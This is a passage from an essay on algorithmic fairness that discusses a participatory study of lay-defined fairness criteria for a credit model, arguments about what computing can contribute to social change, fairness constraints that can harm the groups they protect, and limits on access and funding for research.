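In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without AI training can define fairness for themselves. They recruited 18 people, 12 of whom had been approved for a loan before. The researchers trained a simple model on a public German dataset of 1,000 cases to sort people into good and bad credit risks, then showed it to the participants.

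Participants worked individually, for about 95 minutes on average. They began by describing fairness in their own words. After the researchers explained eight existing metrics, the participants turned their ideas into measurable criteria, with help from the researchers and a purpose-built program. They then chose how much unfairness to tolerate and saw how the model performed. In total, they produced 47 criteria.

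| Type of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | Among people with good credit, unskilled workers are as likely as others to receive a good rating |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 | Changing someone's gender never changes the prediction, and men and women receive good ratings at the same rate |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | Among people with bad credit and short loans, foreign workers are as likely as others to receive a good rating |
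| A rule about the model's inputs | 18 | Developers leave out gender, foreign-worker status and telephone information |

An expert's audit might well have missed some of these concerns. Only two of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric were about age or gender. Some participants wanted to protect people with more than two dependants. One wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas credit researchers usually protect only the young. Two-thirds of the participants set rules for the model's inputs, which the common metrics do not cover.

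Participants also ran into familiar conflicts, for example within the criterion that combines two demands about gender. A model that ignores gender meets the first demand but may still give good ratings to more men than women. Separate cut-offs for men and women would close that gap, but changing someone's gender could then change their rating. Participants worked alone, so they did not have to reconcile their criteria with anyone else's.

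The study gave its participants no power to decide anything. No lender took part, so nobody had to follow the criteria. The researchers had already chosen the data, the model and the task, and the task did not include deciding whether a bank should score people this way at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council at least advised on a real system, though the city could ignore its advice.

To give participants power, a lender would have to promise in advance to withdraw a model that failed the participants' criteria. If those criteria conflicted, someone would also have to decide which to use, and that person could largely determine the result.

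### What technical researchers can contribute

Computer scientists can often retrain a model but can seldom change bail law or build affordable flats, which is a practical reason for them to work on technical problems. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), Abebe, Barocas and colleagues accept much of the critics' case but argue that such work can also help people who want deeper reform. They argue that computing can diagnose social problems, formalise them, rebut false promises and draw attention to old injustices.

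A diagnosis measures a problem that people may only have suspected. For example, Latanya Sweeney found that arrest-related advertisements were more likely to appear in searches for first names common among Black Americans. The measurement gave critics evidence, though it did not fix anything.

Formalising a problem means stating it precisely enough for a computer, and doing so can expose a choice that vague language hides. Suppose a charity can help one of two families avoid eviction. Its help would cut the first family's risk from 90% to 85%, or the second's from 40% to 10%. The charity should help the second family if it wants as few evictions as possible, but the first if it wants to reduce the risk of whichever family is worst off. Abebe and colleagues cite a study of subsidies in which two such aims could lead to exactly opposite rankings of households.

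The same approach can expose a poorly chosen prediction target. At a bail hearing, the legal question is whether the defendant will flee or seriously hurt someone. Some risk scores instead predict whether the defendant will miss any hearing, which groups people who flee with people who had no transport or confused the date. Critics could point out this difference because the designers had to write down what they were predicting.

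Technical experts are also well placed to explain what software cannot do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement wanted software that could predict whether a visa applicant would be a "positively contributing member of society". A group of computing scholars wrote that no method could measure this reliably, and the agency later abandoned the plan. The scholars may have helped to change the agency's policy without building anything.

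Finally, an algorithm can draw attention to an older problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is mainly about poverty, and Abebe and colleagues think it attracted more readers because it approached the subject through technology.

They also warn that each of these contributions can go wrong. The four-fifths rule began as a guide to possible discrimination, but some practitioners now treat it as the target. Critics who want to end a surveillance system may complain about its mistakes and prompt its makers to improve it instead. And readers who blame an algorithm for poverty may overlook the policies it carries out.

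### Fairness rules that leave people worse off

Some technical researchers reject fairness constraints for reasons that have little to do with power. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* that the constraints often harm the people they are supposed to protect. Their main example is diabetes screening, which they assume is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%.

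Using survey data on 18,000 US adults, the researchers first tested a model that ignored race and ethnicity. It underestimated diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. About 2% of the Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1.15% had diabetes, so patients in that group should have been screened. The model would have denied a worthwhile test to nearly 14% of Asian patients, and recommended a test with more expected drawbacks than benefits to about 9% of white patients.

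When the model took race and ethnicity into account, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients were above the 1.5% cut-off. The researchers then worked out which cut-offs would satisfy two common metrics.

| Rule | Cut-off for white patients | Cut-off for Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone who is likely to benefit | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Screen 85% of each group | About 1% | About 2.5% |
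| Miss the same share of diabetes cases in each group | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Under either fairness rule, some Asian patients would go without a test they need, while some white patients would get a test that isn't worth the trouble. Half of Luo and colleagues' participants wanted to ban certain features from the credit model, but such a ban can similarly hurt the group it is meant to protect. Whether it would in lending depends on the data.

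Diabetes is a favourable example because the clinic and the patient want the same thing and there are enough tests for everyone. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also simulate a harder case, in which a city has $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents. Black residents live farther away on average, so their rides cost more. The plan that gets the most people to court produces 730 extra appearances and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides would reduce the extra appearances to 710.

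The researchers say neither plan is the only correct one. A critic concerned with power would also ask who set the budget and why a missed hearing should lead to arrest. These are good questions, but the city would still have to divide whatever money it had.

### Whether small fixes prevent larger ones

Narayanan thinks the debate about fair algorithms comes close to a category error, but he credits the fairness movement with several changes. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased CV screener, and a UK police force changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. He also cites an outside evaluation from 2025 to balance Facebook's account of its own system.

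Narayanan thinks such cases are rare. In 2016, an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks scholars cannot determine how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should repair, because that is a question for democratic politics.

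Some critics claim that small improvements prevent deeper reform. Narayanan calls this "hard to test empirically". A researcher could count later reforms in cities that require bias audits and in cities that do not. But cities that require audits may already be keener on reform, so audits could seem to encourage reform even if they slowed it down.

The hiring industry fits the critics' claim. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. One product gave an applicant much higher scores when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to the video interview. A product that raised scores this way equally for every group could still pass a bias audit.

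Face analysis is evidence that narrower fixes need not prevent wider change. Microsoft and IBM made their products more accurate after Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, but several US cities still banned the police from using facial recognition. Abebe and colleagues credit later research and advocacy with helping to bring about such limits. They also mention a Los Angeles system for allocating scarce housing to homeless people, which informed a city strategy in 2016. The city then increased funding for low-income housing.

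These cases may differ because of who could use the results. A vendor can show customers its certificate and decline further questions, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru published their figures, so anyone could use them to demand more. Both can happen in the same project. In Amsterdam, reweighting the data allowed the city to continue with Smart Check, but the city's own count of wrongly flagged applicants later gave an alderman a reason to stop it.

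### Access, funding and authority

Wider studies often depend on the cooperation of the people they examine. The team behind the judges' score obtained court records as university researchers studying trends in bail decisions. That study stopped when the state decided it was too politically risky to let its data be used to question judges' behaviour, and the team later reused the records for the score. Elsewhere, volunteers from groups such as Court Watch NYC sit in courtrooms and write down information that courts often refuse to release. In 2019, France banned data analytics that reveal the identity of individual judges, which seems to rule out a public score for named judges there.

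Companies can be just as closed. Abebe and colleagues note that outside researchers have to work around the limits set by the firms they study, and that breaking a website's terms of service may expose them to prosecution under a disputed reading of US law. These obstacles affect narrow audits too, but an auditor who needs only a product's outputs can sometimes buy the product, while a researcher who wants to know why managers chose a target has to talk to the managers. Passi and Barocas could do this at CarCorp's parent company because one of them worked there.

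Funding and careers also influence which studies researchers attempt. Fujitsu paid for part of Luo and colleagues' work and employs one of the researchers. This does not show that the company affected the findings, but a company has more reason to pay for research on what the public considers fair than on how its own executives make decisions. Green adds that computer science departments discourage qualitative research and value new methods above social impact, so spending a year interviewing judges may be a career risk for a young researcher.

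A lender that wanted to give borrowers real authority would have to pay for their time, show them how its model works and let them stop it. Luo and colleagues' participants had no training in AI, but after their sessions they scored an average of 88.9 out of 100 on a test of fairness concepts. This suggests that people can learn enough to take part if someone explains the system to them, though some lenders might object that the subject is too technical. The participants were a small group recruited through a university and had researchers to help them, so other borrowers might find it harder.
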